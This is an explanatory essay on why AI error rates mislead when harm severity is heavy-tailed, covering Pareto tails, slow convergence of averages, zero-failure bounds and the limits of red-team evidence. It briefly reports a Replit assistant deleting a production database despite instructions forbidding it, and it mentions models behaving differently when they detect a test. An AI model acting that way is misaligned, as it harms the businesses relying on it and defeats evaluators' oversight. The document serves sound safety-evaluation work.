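# Why average error rates mislead when harm severity is heavy-tailed

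## What an error rate measures and what it leaves out

The error rate of an AI system is the share of test cases that count as failures. A failure might be a wrong answer in a knowledge test, a harmful reply in a safety test, or a botched job in a test of an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools as well as producing text). If a tester gives a chatbot 10,000 prompts and 100 of the replies fail, the error rate is 1%. Testers often report safety results as a harmless response rate instead, which here would be 99%. AI evaluations usually use pass/fail counts, which are easy to collect and to compare across systems.

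An error rate counts every failure equally. A wrong date in a history answer adds one to the total, and so does a deleted customer database. This hardly matters when all failures do roughly equal damage, because a system with half the error rate then does about half the harm. But if a few failures do most of the damage, a system with a lower error rate can do much more harm than one with a higher rate.

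In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object on these grounds to ranking agents by average success rate, which does not distinguish a harmless formatting mistake from the deletion of files. They cite a real case in which an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database (the live one a business runs on), although its instructions forbade this. A tally of completed tasks would count the deletion as one failed task.

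### From error rate to expected harm

Severity is how much harm one failure does, measured on a ratio scale, where twice the number means twice the harm. The unit can be money lost, hours of outage or people affected. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy. R-BED requires a ratio scale and rules out turning rough grades into numbers and averaging them. Rabanser and colleagues do convert grades to numbers, giving low, medium and high violations the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the worst possible violation counts four times as much as a mild one.

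Once a tester has a severity for each test case, with zero for the cases that went well, the ordinary average of those values is the sample mean of harm. Expected harm is the long-run average per use, the number that the sample mean approaches as testing goes on. It splits into two factors:

expected harm = failure probability × mean severity of a failure

An error rate estimates only the probability of failure, not the severity of the harm that follows. The EU's AI Act includes both in its definition of risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, risk is a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is, though the Act does not prescribe multiplying them.

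Srivastava adds a third factor between the other two, the probability that a failure leads to any harm. If a customer-service assistant tries to pay a refund above its limit and a check on the server blocks the payment, the assistant has failed but nobody has lost anything. The two-factor version gives a blocked failure a severity of zero, which lowers the mean severity, so both versions give the same expected harm. Neither version covers harm that arises without a failure, through misuse or through a system working as its makers intended. Srivastava treats those cases separately.

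An error rate also needs a stated unit of use before anyone multiplies it by the number of uses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action in a task of T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at any one step. By this formula, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has an error rate of about 9.5% per 100-step task.

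### Heavy tails and the tail index

A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total. Many writers use "fat-tailed" for the same thing. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) contrasts body weight with wealth. No human being weighs as much as ten average adults, so adding one more person to a large group barely changes its total weight. A single person can, however, own more than the poorest two billion people together, and adding that person to a group changes its total wealth beyond recognition. (Many rare kinds of input, such as the odd road scenes that defeat self-driving cars, are a different thing from a few enormous harms, although *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) uses "long tail" for both.)

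The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. In its simplest form the smallest possible value is 1, and the probability that a value X exceeds some level x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 3, a failure ten times as severe is a thousand times as rare, but if α is 1, it is only ten times as rare. When α is 1, failures with severities between 1 and 10 contribute as much to the mean as those between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. These ranges continue without end, so the mean is infinite. The variance, which measures spread through squared values, becomes infinite in the same way when α is 2. The following values come from the formula.

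| Tail index α | Mean severity | Variance | Chance that a failure exceeds 100 | Share of all harm from the worst 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1.16 | 7.25 | infinite | about 1 in 210 | 53% |

The bottom row is the "80/20" rule, under which 20% of the cases account for 80% of the total. Real harms have a ceiling, if only the number of people alive, but it makes little difference in practice because no realistic sample comes near it.

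When severity is heavy-tailed, using a "typical" severity instead of the mean in the expected-harm formula gives a misleading result. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, calculates the size of the error by taking a threshold K that marks a disaster and comparing K times the probability of exceeding it with the true expected loss from all events above K. For thin-tailed quantities such as body weight, the two figures converge as K rises, because an event that exceeds a high threshold usually exceeds it by little. For a Pareto distribution, the true figure stays larger by a factor of α/(α − 1), however high the threshold. At α = 1.16, the factor is just over 7. Taleb concludes that no collapse or disaster is typical under fat tails, and that a yes/no forecast of one is a poor measure of the loss it would cause.

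### Two assistants

In an invented example, Assistant A fails in 2% of uses, and each failure causes 1 unit of harm. Its expected harm is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 units per use.

Assistant B fails in only 1% of uses. Of its failures, 999 in a thousand cost 1 unit, and the remaining one costs 10,000. So for B:

mean severity of a failure = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 11

expected harm = 0.01 × 11 ≈ 0.11

B has half the error rate of A but more than five times the expected harm. About 91% of that harm comes from a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses.

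Now suppose a tester runs each assistant on 10,000 prompts that resemble real use. A fails about 200 times and B about 100 times. Chance alone moves these counts by around 14 and 10, so the test will almost always correctly rank B as having the lower error rate.

The tester could also record how much harm each failure caused. The probability that B's test contains no severe failure is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. In those tests, B's average harm is near 0.01 units per use, which is half of A's figure and an eleventh of B's true one. Nearly all of the other tests contain exactly one severe failure, which raises the average to about 1.01, roughly nine times the true figure. No test of this size can produce a figure close to 0.11. If the tester replaced the true harms with scores of 0.25 for a mild failure and 1 for a severe one, B would look about twice as safe as A, even with its severe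 failures counted at their expected frequency.

Severity in B is capped at 10,000, so its variance is finite. The problem would be worse with a Pareto distribution whose tail index is low enough to make the variance infinite.

### Three problems, with different remedies

People often run together three things that go wrong with B.

An error rate doesn't include severity, and more testing doesn't change that. Even after a billion prompts, B's measured error rate would be almost exactly 1%, and B would still look better than A. Correcting the comparison requires measuring severity as well.

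Real models show a milder version of the same pattern. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions, many of them designed as traps, to 21 open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Other language models graded each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for outright fabrication. Among pairs of models whose error rates lay within five percentage points of each other, Wang found 58 that differed significantly in how many errors scored 3 or more. The paper's headline result, based on scores aligned with human raters, is that 85 of the 210 possible pairs had similar error rates but clearly different slopes in the upper part of the severity distribution. This result is less reliable because Wang fitted the slopes from different starting points for different models. When a check on the machine-graded scores used one common starting point, the number of pairs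 ranged from 2 to 38 depending on the point chosen. The experiment is still decent evidence that equal error rates can hide different mixtures of mild and serious errors. It cannot establish that the harm itself is heavy-tailed, because the severity scale is bounded and a 4 does not represent twice the harm of a 2. Wang also proves the general point illustrated by the two assistants, that any error rate can occur with any severity profile.

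Older branches of engineering deal with this by setting a separate target for the worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's figure of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They apply the same principle to their own scoring by leaving safety out of the overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would otherwise score well. In *Safety Engineering*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Hendrycks likewise writes that competent risk management requires attention to improbable, high-impact events.

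**Average harm converges slowly.** This problem remains even when the tester records severity. B's harm per use has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 32 units, nearly 300 times its mean, so the tester would need around 8 million prompts to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true mean. A heavier tail would require even more. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, explains that for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, an extremely large sum is almost always due to one extremely large term, with the others contributing very little. A sample mean is a sum divided by the number of cases, so its value depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of the rare extreme cases. The sample mean still converges as long as the true mean is finite, but the tester needs much more data or outside knowledge about the shape of the tail.

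**A rare failure may never appear in the test.** A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses will be absent from about 90% of 10,000-prompt tests, whether it causes 10,000 units of harm or one. Every test has a detection floor, a frequency below which it can't be expected to show a failure. For 10,000 prompts, that floor is around one in 10,000. If people used B a million times a day, the severe failure would still occur about ten times daily.

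*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives an extreme example of this problem. An AI engineering assistant must never propose an action that causes large-scale harm. If the probability of such a proposal is low enough, even billions of sampled inputs might not include one that leads to it, and training the assistant for good average performance may do little to control that probability. A larger test can detect rarer failures, but some will still be too rare to appear in it, and the tester needs some way to estimate their probability without having seen them.

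The error rate itself is still easy to estimate. A pass/fail result takes only the values 0 and 1, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the failure probability, and can never exceed 0.25. As Taleb notes in the paper on binary forecasts, an average of n such results has a standard deviation of √((p − p²)/n) whatever the distribution of the underlying quantity. For B and 10,000 prompts, that is 0.1 percentage points, whether the severe failure caused ten units of harm or ten billion. A narrow error bar around B's 1% is therefore justified, but a reader who takes it for precision about harm will be badly misled.

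## How sample averages behave when a few harms dominate the total

A tester who records the severity of every failure can average the results, and two theorems explain why this usually works. Under the law of large numbers, the average of n independent observations from the same distribution approaches the true mean as n grows, as long as that mean is finite. If the variance is also finite, the central limit theorem applies, and the error of the average in a large sample roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation. The usual error bar of two standard errors either side of an average depends on the central limit theorem.

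Both theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity, and neither specifies how large n has to be. Much of Taleb's book on fat tails concerns the gap between those limits and samples of realistic size. Both theorems assume that observations are independent, or nearly so. A single flaw that causes many failures at once would violate this assumption and make sample averages less reliable, but the calculations below ignore this problem.

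Below, severity follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, and n is the number of failures, not prompts. A system with a 1% error rate produces about 100 failures in 10,000 prompts. The error rate is easy to estimate, so nearly all the uncertainty about expected harm comes from the mean severity.

### Averages without a finite variance

When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, harm severity has a finite mean but infinite variance. The law of large numbers still holds, but the ordinary central limit theorem does not, and the sample average's error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

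The new rate follows from the size of the largest failure. The probability that a failure exceeds n^(1/α) is 1/n, so the worst of n failures usually has a severity somewhere around n^(1/α). With α below 2, that one failure is about as large as the whole sum's typical deviation from its expected value. Dividing by n turns the sum into an average, and the typical error becomes

n^(1/α) / n = n^(−(1−1/α))

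The rigorous version is Paul Lévy's generalized central limit theorem. If we subtract n times the mean from the sum of n observations and divide by a quantity proportional to n^(1/α), the result converges to a stable distribution. A distribution is stable if adding independent copies of a variable that has it gives the same distribution, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The normal distribution is the case α = 2. Stable distributions are the only possible limits for sums of this kind (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*). Harm has no negative values to balance the large positive ones, so when α is below 2 the limiting distribution is lopsided, and the errors shrink with more data but don't become normally distributed.

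To cut the typical error to a tenth, a tester needs 10^(α/(α−1)) times as many failures in the sample. The last two columns of the table are for the next calculation.

| Tail index α | Typical error shrinks as | Data needed for a tenfold gain in precision | Share of the mean beyond the once-in-100 level | Share beyond the once-in-10,000 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (finite variance) | n^(−0.5) | 100 times | 5% | 0.2% |
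| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 1,000 times | 22% | 5% |
| 1.2 | n^(−0.17) | 1,000,000 times | 46% | 22% |
| 1.16 ("80/20") | n^(−0.14) | 18,000,000 times | 53% | 28% |

Halving the error takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, eight times as much at α = 1.5 and 64 times as much at α = 1.2.

At α = 1 or below, there is no finite mean to estimate. A tester can still average the severities in a sample and get a finite number, but that number drifts upward as the sample grows. At α = 0.7, ten times the data makes the typical average about 2.7 times as large. Such distributions are easy to produce. Chen and Wang give the example of the reciprocal of a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1, which has an infinite mean (it follows the Pareto distribution with α = 1).

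*Fat Tails* (Hayes, 2007) describes a more extreme case, a program that rolls a ten-sided die repeatedly, multiplies the results together and stops at the first 1. The average product was around 10^40 or 10^50 over 1,000 runs and roughly 10^90 over a million, while the median stayed near 27,000. Hayes measured an exponent of about 1.07 for the probability density, which corresponds to a tail index of only 0.07. Real harms are unlikely to be nearly that heavy-tailed, but the mechanism is the same. A larger sample has more chances to include an enormous value, and one such value determines the average.

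### The part of the mean that a sample misses

A sample of 100 failures contains little information about failures rarer than one in 100. Under a heavy tail, the worst 1% of failures can account for a large part of all harm, as in the earlier table of tail indices. For a sample of n failures, the Pareto formula gives the share of harm that comes from the worst 1/n.

Let K = n^(1/α), the level that one failure in n exceeds on average. The failures above K contribute to the mean

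∫ from K to ∞ of x · αx^(−α−1) dx = (α/(α−1)) · K^(1−α)

The full mean is α/(α−1), so harms above K contribute a share of K^(1−α), which equals n^(−(1−1/α)). With 100 failures, this share is 46% at α = 1.2 and 22% at α = 1.5. The exponent is the same as in the convergence rate because both depend on failures about as rare as one in n.

The worst failure in a sample may fall above or below K, so Taleb defines the "hidden mean" as the part of the mean that comes from values above the sample's maximum. Averaged over all possible samples of 100 failures, this part is about 43% of the mean at α = 1.2 and 19% at α = 1.5, slightly less than the shares beyond K.

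If the true mean is finite, the sample mean is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true mean. Most sample means fall below the true mean, and a few exceed it by enough to make up the difference.

When α = 1.2, the true mean severity is 6, and about one failure in 100 has a severity above 46. Around 37% of samples of 100 failures contain no failure that severe, and the means of those samples average about 3.2, a little over half the true mean. About one sample in a hundred contains a failure more severe than 2,154, which alone pushes the sample mean above 21, more than three times the true mean. About one sample in a thousand contains a failure above 14,600, which gives a sample mean of at least 146.

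The low samples also look precise. In a typical sample with nothing above 46, the standard deviation of the severities is about 4.5, so the tester would calculate a standard error of 0.45 and report a mean severity of 3.2, with a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 4.1. The true mean is six standard errors higher. The interval formula assumes that the variance is finite and can be estimated from the sample, but the sample is missing the severe failures that would have raised the mean and widened the interval.

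The share of samples that average below the true mean depends on α. At α = 1.2, a single failure has an 88% chance of being less severe than the mean. As more failures are averaged, the probability that their average falls below the mean approaches 1/α, by a standard result on one-sided stable distributions. This limit is 83% at α = 1.2 and 67% at α = 1.5. Collecting more data makes the shortfalls smaller, but does not bring their probability to the 50% that a tester would expect from a normal distribution.

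Insurers have long known about this pattern, which can occur even when the variance is finite. In *Yep, We're Skewed*, the actuary Fleming (2008) simulated claims from lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the claim is normal and the variance is always finite. When the standard deviation was ten times the mean, the most likely average was 85% of the true mean for 500 claims and 96% for 10,000. Assistant B in the earlier example had a standard deviation nearly 300 times its mean. Fleming adds that most individual customers, each with a small sample, see losses below the long-run average and think their premiums are too high. An organisation that has used an AI system for a year without a serious incident is in much the same position.

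A tester can estimate the mean better by using the shape of the tail than by averaging the observed severities. For a Pareto distribution with smallest value 1, the best-fitting α is the number of failures divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their severities. Taking logarithms greatly reduces the influence of extreme values, so this estimate converges quickly. The formula α/(α−1) then gives an estimate of the mean that includes the contribution of failures more severe than any observed. In Taleb's simulations at α = 1.2, with samples of 100 and 1,000, this method estimated the true mean more reliably than the sample mean did.

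The fitted mean is still rough. With 100 failures and a true α of 1.2, the standard error of the estimated α is about 0.12. An estimate one standard error too high gives a mean severity of 4.1, and an estimate one standard error too low gives 13.5. The method also assumes that the Pareto shape continues far beyond the data, which the data cannot confirm. Taleb (2012) shows in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* that if several values of α are possible, the lowest eventually dominates the tail, however improbable it is. Suppose α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.6. Using the midpoint of 1.4 gives a mean of 3.5, but averaging the means for the two values gives 4.3. The midpoint also understates the chance of a failure above 10,000 by a factor of three, and of one above a million by a factor of eight.

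Robust estimators limit the influence of any single observation. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) motivates them by noting that even one outlier can greatly change the sample mean, and *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) studies how accurate such estimators can be, including when the variance is infinite.

### Taleb's κ and how much data is enough

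The tail index determines how fast the error in a sample average shrinks in the long run, but it is a poor guide to samples of moderate size. A Pareto distribution with α = 3 has a finite variance, so its sample averages eventually follow a roughly normal distribution, but 30 or 100 observations may be too few for that approximation to hold. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a metric, κ (kappa), for comparing distributions at a given sample size.

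The metric uses the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, which stays finite even when the variance does not. Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of a sum of n independent observations. Then κ is the number that satisfies

M(n) / M(1) = n^(1/(2−κ))

or, solved for κ,

κ = 2 − log n / log(M(n)/M(1))

For a normal distribution, M(n) grows as √n and κ is 0. If κ were 1, M(n) would grow as fast as n, and averaging would not reduce the error. A stable distribution with tail index α has κ = 2 − α at every sample size, but for most other distributions κ changes with n. For the Pareto distribution with α = 3, Taleb's tables give a κ of 0.465 for a sum of two observations, 0.325 for 30 and 0.281 for 100. Taleb considers the normal approximation unreliable when κ is above 0.15. By this standard, even 100 observations from this Pareto distribution are too few to use the approximation,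 even though its variance is finite.

The metric is sound, but the sample-size formula that comes with it is not. Taleb asks how many observations n_v from a heavy-tailed distribution give an average as precise as n_g Gaussian observations, when both distributions start with the same M(1). The published answer is n_g^(1/(1−κ)). It does not follow from the definition. Dividing M(n) by n gives the mean absolute error of an average, so the two errors are equal when

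n_v^(1/(2−κ) − 1) = n_g^(−1/2)

Solving for n_v gives

n_v = n_g^((2−κ)/(2(1−κ)))

The two formulas agree when κ is 0 and differ more as κ rises. We can check them against stable distributions, whose convergence rate is known exactly. At α = 1.5, where κ is 0.5, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so matching 30 Gaussian observations takes 30^1.5, or about 164. The corrected formula gives that number, while the published one gives 900.

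The published examples also use the κ for a sum of two observations, which is too high for larger samples. Both choices inflate the result. The table compares the published figures with recalculated ones.

| Distribution | Published sample size to match 30 Gaussian observations | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Student t with 3 degrees of freedom (symmetric, α = 3) | 120 | 44 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 543 | 58 to 68 |
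| Pareto "80/20", α ≈ 1.14 | more than 10^9 | about 1.6 million |

The first recalculated figure comes from an exact expression for M(n) that Taleb derives. For the Pareto distribution with α = 3, the κ values for 100 and 30 observations give 58 and 68, and the answer lies between them. The central limit theorem gives an independent upper bound. For this distribution, the mean absolute error approaches 0.80σ/√n from below as the sample grows. With σ = 0.866 and M(1) = 0.444, the bound is 30 × (0.80 × 0.866/0.444)², or about 73.

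For the "80/20" case, putting the limiting value κ = 0.86 into the published formula gives about 3.5 × 10^10 observations, roughly a billion times the 30 needed in the Gaussian case. The corrected formula gives about a million. A direct calculation from the limiting stable distribution, which also accounts for that distribution's width, gives 1.6 million.

Elsewhere in the book, Taleb gives 10^11 for the "80/20" case, which is correct for the comparison he makes. He uses distributions with the same scale parameter instead of the same mean absolute deviation, so the heavy-tailed one starts out much more spread out. The size of any such multiple therefore depends on which property the two distributions share. The rates in the first table do not depend on this choice, because they compare a distribution only with itself at different sample sizes.

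The correction matters most for moderately heavy tails. If severity has a tail index α of 3, a tester needs roughly twice as many observations as in the Gaussian case, which is practical, rather than 18 times as many. When α is near 1.14, the tester still needs 1.6 million failures after the correction, or 160 million prompts at an error rate of 1%. The average from that sample would only be as precise as one from 30 Gaussian observations with the same initial spread.

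### The objection that harm is bounded

One objection is that real harm has a ceiling. Any bounded quantity has a finite mean and variance, so both theorems apply and the error must eventually shrink as 1/√n.

The objection is mathematically correct, and for practical testing it changes very little. Suppose severity is Pareto with α = 1.2, but no failure can do more than H units of harm, and any that would have exceeded H counts as H. The mean becomes

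1 + (1 − H^(1−α))/(α−1)

With the cap H at a million units, the mean is about 5.7, compared with 6 without the cap. The variance is now finite, but the standard deviation is about 397, roughly 70 times the mean. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean would require around 490,000 failures, or 49 million prompts at an error rate of 1%.

A small sample is almost never affected by the cap. The probability that a failure reaches a million units is about 6 in 100 million, so only about six in a million samples of 100 failures would include one. The rest would have the same averages and error bars with or without the cap. The cap also only slightly reduces the share of the mean that comes from failures above the once-in-100 level, from 46% to 43%. A tester would need around 16 million failures to expect even one at the cap. Until samples approach that size, the average behaves much as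 it would if severity had no limit.

When α is 1 or below, a cap makes the mean finite but also largely determines its value. At α = 1 the capped mean is 1 + ln H, which is 14.8 for a cap of a million and 21.7 for a cap of a billion. At α = 0.8 it is 75 for the lower cap and 311 for the higher one, so a tester who is unsure which cap is right is unsure of the expected harm by a factor of four. No realistic sample would show which cap is right. Chen and Wang acknowledge the objection that losses must be bounded because the world's money is finite. They answer that infinite-mean models fit many loss records better, and that adding bounds or lighter tails can give varying or even misleading results.

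A much lower cap makes the average easier to estimate. If the limit is 1,000 units instead of a million, still with α = 1.2, the mean falls only to 4.7, but the standard deviation drops from 397 to about 25. The tester then needs around 2,700 failures for the same relative precision, instead of 490,000. The customer-service assistant has such a cap because a server check limits its refunds. Taleb recommends limiting exposure to heavy-tailed risks in general, so that nobody has to estimate the far tail. This works only if the limit also holds for the most severe failures, and a test that contains none of them gives little evidence that it does.

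## What a test with no failures can prove about rare failures

The evidence in a zero-failure result depends on how unlikely that result would have been if failures were common. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

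p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is called the "rule of three", and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper. Even for 20 trials, it gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

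The 95% is a property of the method. A system whose true failure rate exceeds the bound would have less than a 5% chance of getting through the test with no failures. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system's rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

### From 10,000 clean prompts to a billion uses

After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. Multiplying a failure rate by the volume of use gives the expected number of failures, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does for language models. The test result is therefore compatible with zero to 300 expected failures in a million uses, or zero to 300,000 in a billion. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion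 prompts without a failure.

The rule also works for one type of failure when other types occur, as long as the tester defined that type before the test. In a test of 10,000 prompts, Assistant B from the earlier example produces about 100 mild failures, and in 90% of such tests it produces no severe ones. When it produces none, the upper bound on its severe failure rate is one in 3,333, which is 30 times the true rate.

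A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't estimate the rate itself. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, both before and after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Both versions get the same bound of 0.15% (3/2,000), so the test can't show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. The paper then presents a method that reaches lower rates. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance has drug safety specialists use the upper bound, 3/n, to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is.

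The count must also include every trial. A tester who finds a failure, patches it and restarts the count from zero is assuming the patch worked. If it didn't, and the true rate is one in 3,333, each new run of 10,000 prompts has a 5% chance of showing no failures. After 14 such runs, it is more likely than not that at least one will have shown none.

Developers patch failures as they find them, so the failures that remain are ones nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid no matter how often developers check it or when they stop testing. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a standard bound that doesn't allow for repeated checking. It covers only the probability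 of a new kind of failure, not its severity.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Another way to weigh a clean result is to compare how well two possible failure rates explain it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Let p_u be an unacceptable rate and p_s a lower, acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

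Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

The tester multiplies the earlier odds on the higher rate by Λ to get the new odds. In most examples, Kaur sets p_s to half of p_u because, according to Kaur, a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports.

One example compares failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 using 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A test with no failures gives Λ = 0.77, meaning that this result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. A tester who first thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

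To multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ or less, the tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

Kaur's figures for the number of clean prompts are as follows.

| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
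| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The top row supports Kaur's argument that critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have overcorrected. If 138 prompts produce no failures, the odds that the system has a 1% harm rate rather than the lower rate are halved. If 520 produce none, those odds fall by a factor of almost 14. A system with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, so even one failure in 520 would favour the lower rate.

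For rare harms the evidence runs out. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below

ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10^(−5)

or about one in 72,000. B's severe failure, at one in 100,000, is below this boundary. A clean run of 100,000 prompts would multiply the odds on that rate, as against half of it, by only 0.61.

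The boundary depends on how many prompts a tester can run and which failure rates they compare. Doubling the number of prompts halves the boundary, and so does comparing the higher rate with zero instead of with half its value. Rarer failures need proportionally more prompts. At the same standard, testing for a failure rate of one in a billion would take about 1.4 billion prompts without a failure.

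Kaur bases the required factor τ on how bad each wrong decision would be. If deploying an unsafe system is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, τ is 1/L. With L at 100 and a rate of one in 10,000, the tester needs the 92,097 prompts in the table. Raising L to 10,000 only doubles that number, because the formula uses the logarithm of τ. This is a weak way to account for severity. It treats deployment at the lower rate as harmless, although half the failure rate still means half the expected harm, which may be far too much if each failure is disastrous.

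### Independence, scoring and more discriminating tests

Test prompts are rarely independent. Developers often write many variants of the same template, and a system that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others too. Kaur's standard correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family of variants and ρ is the correlation within it. For families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts count as about 2,900, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.10%. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from family to family. With the same inputs, that model gives an upper bound of about 0.06%, twice the original.

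The prompts must also represent real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The query sample wasn't chosen to capture deliberate attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmark prompts represent them. But without some assumption connecting the test to deployment, a test with no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use.

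Each calculation also applies to only one scoring rule, which determines which outputs count as failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its outputs, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore raises GPT-OSS's failure rate but barely changes Gemma's. Kaur notes that a stricter rule, which also flags borderline outputs, raises the measured rate and can move a type of harm above the boundary. A test with no failures under the stricter rule is stronger evidence about borderline outputs, but it is stronger evidence about catastrophic ones only if the two tend to rise and fall together. The rule-of-three bound is still 3/n.

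More discriminating tests also move the boundary. Suppose a skilled team would succeed in getting harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries once and fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 1/9. A benchmark used to distinguish failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide evidence that strong. The strength of the team's evidence also depends on how often it would succeed against acceptable models. If that rate were 85% instead of 10%, five failed attempts would shift the odds less than the single failed attempt did.

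These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. Measuring them would require running the same attack on models known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable, and the result would mislead if a model behaved differently when it detected a test. An attempt is also a whole campaign started afresh, so a hundred prompts that build on one another count as one trial. Most importantly, a failed campaign is evidence about whether attackers can get harmful output from the model, but it doesn't show how often ordinary use would produce it.

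### Adding severity to the bound

After a clean test, the earlier formula for expected harm gives

expected harm ≤ (3/n) × (upper bound on mean severity)

The test provides only the factor 3/n. Severity is observable only when something fails, so a zero-failure result contains no data about it.

Suppose a tester runs B on 10,000 prompts, sees no severe failure and knows that a severe failure causes 10,000 units of harm. Severe failures could still cause as much as 3 units of harm per use, compared with a true figure of 0.1. If the tester knew only that mean severity was below a million units, the bound would be 300. To prove that severe failures add less than 0.02 units per use, which is Assistant A's entire expected harm, the tester would need to run 1.5 million prompts without seeing a severe failure. B would almost certainly fail that test, since it would produce about 15 severe failures.

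Multiplying a 95% bound by a severity gives a cautious figure that can be a poor guide to decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommend using all the available information to form a probability distribution for the rate. When a test finds no failures, the result depends heavily on the starting distribution, or prior. After 10,000 clean prompts, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of about one in 10,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice for a tester with no earlier information, gives about one in 20,000.

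### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Even a large sample can't give the tester a bound on mean severity without an assumption about the tail. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that, without such an assumption, no method gives a valid, finite upper confidence limit for a mean.

A rare enough event can change the mean harm without appearing in the data. Suppose a method uses the harm recorded in n uses to calculate a 95% upper limit on the mean harm, and for some system that limit is finite more than 5% of the time. Then, for some number M, the limit is below M more than 5% of the time.

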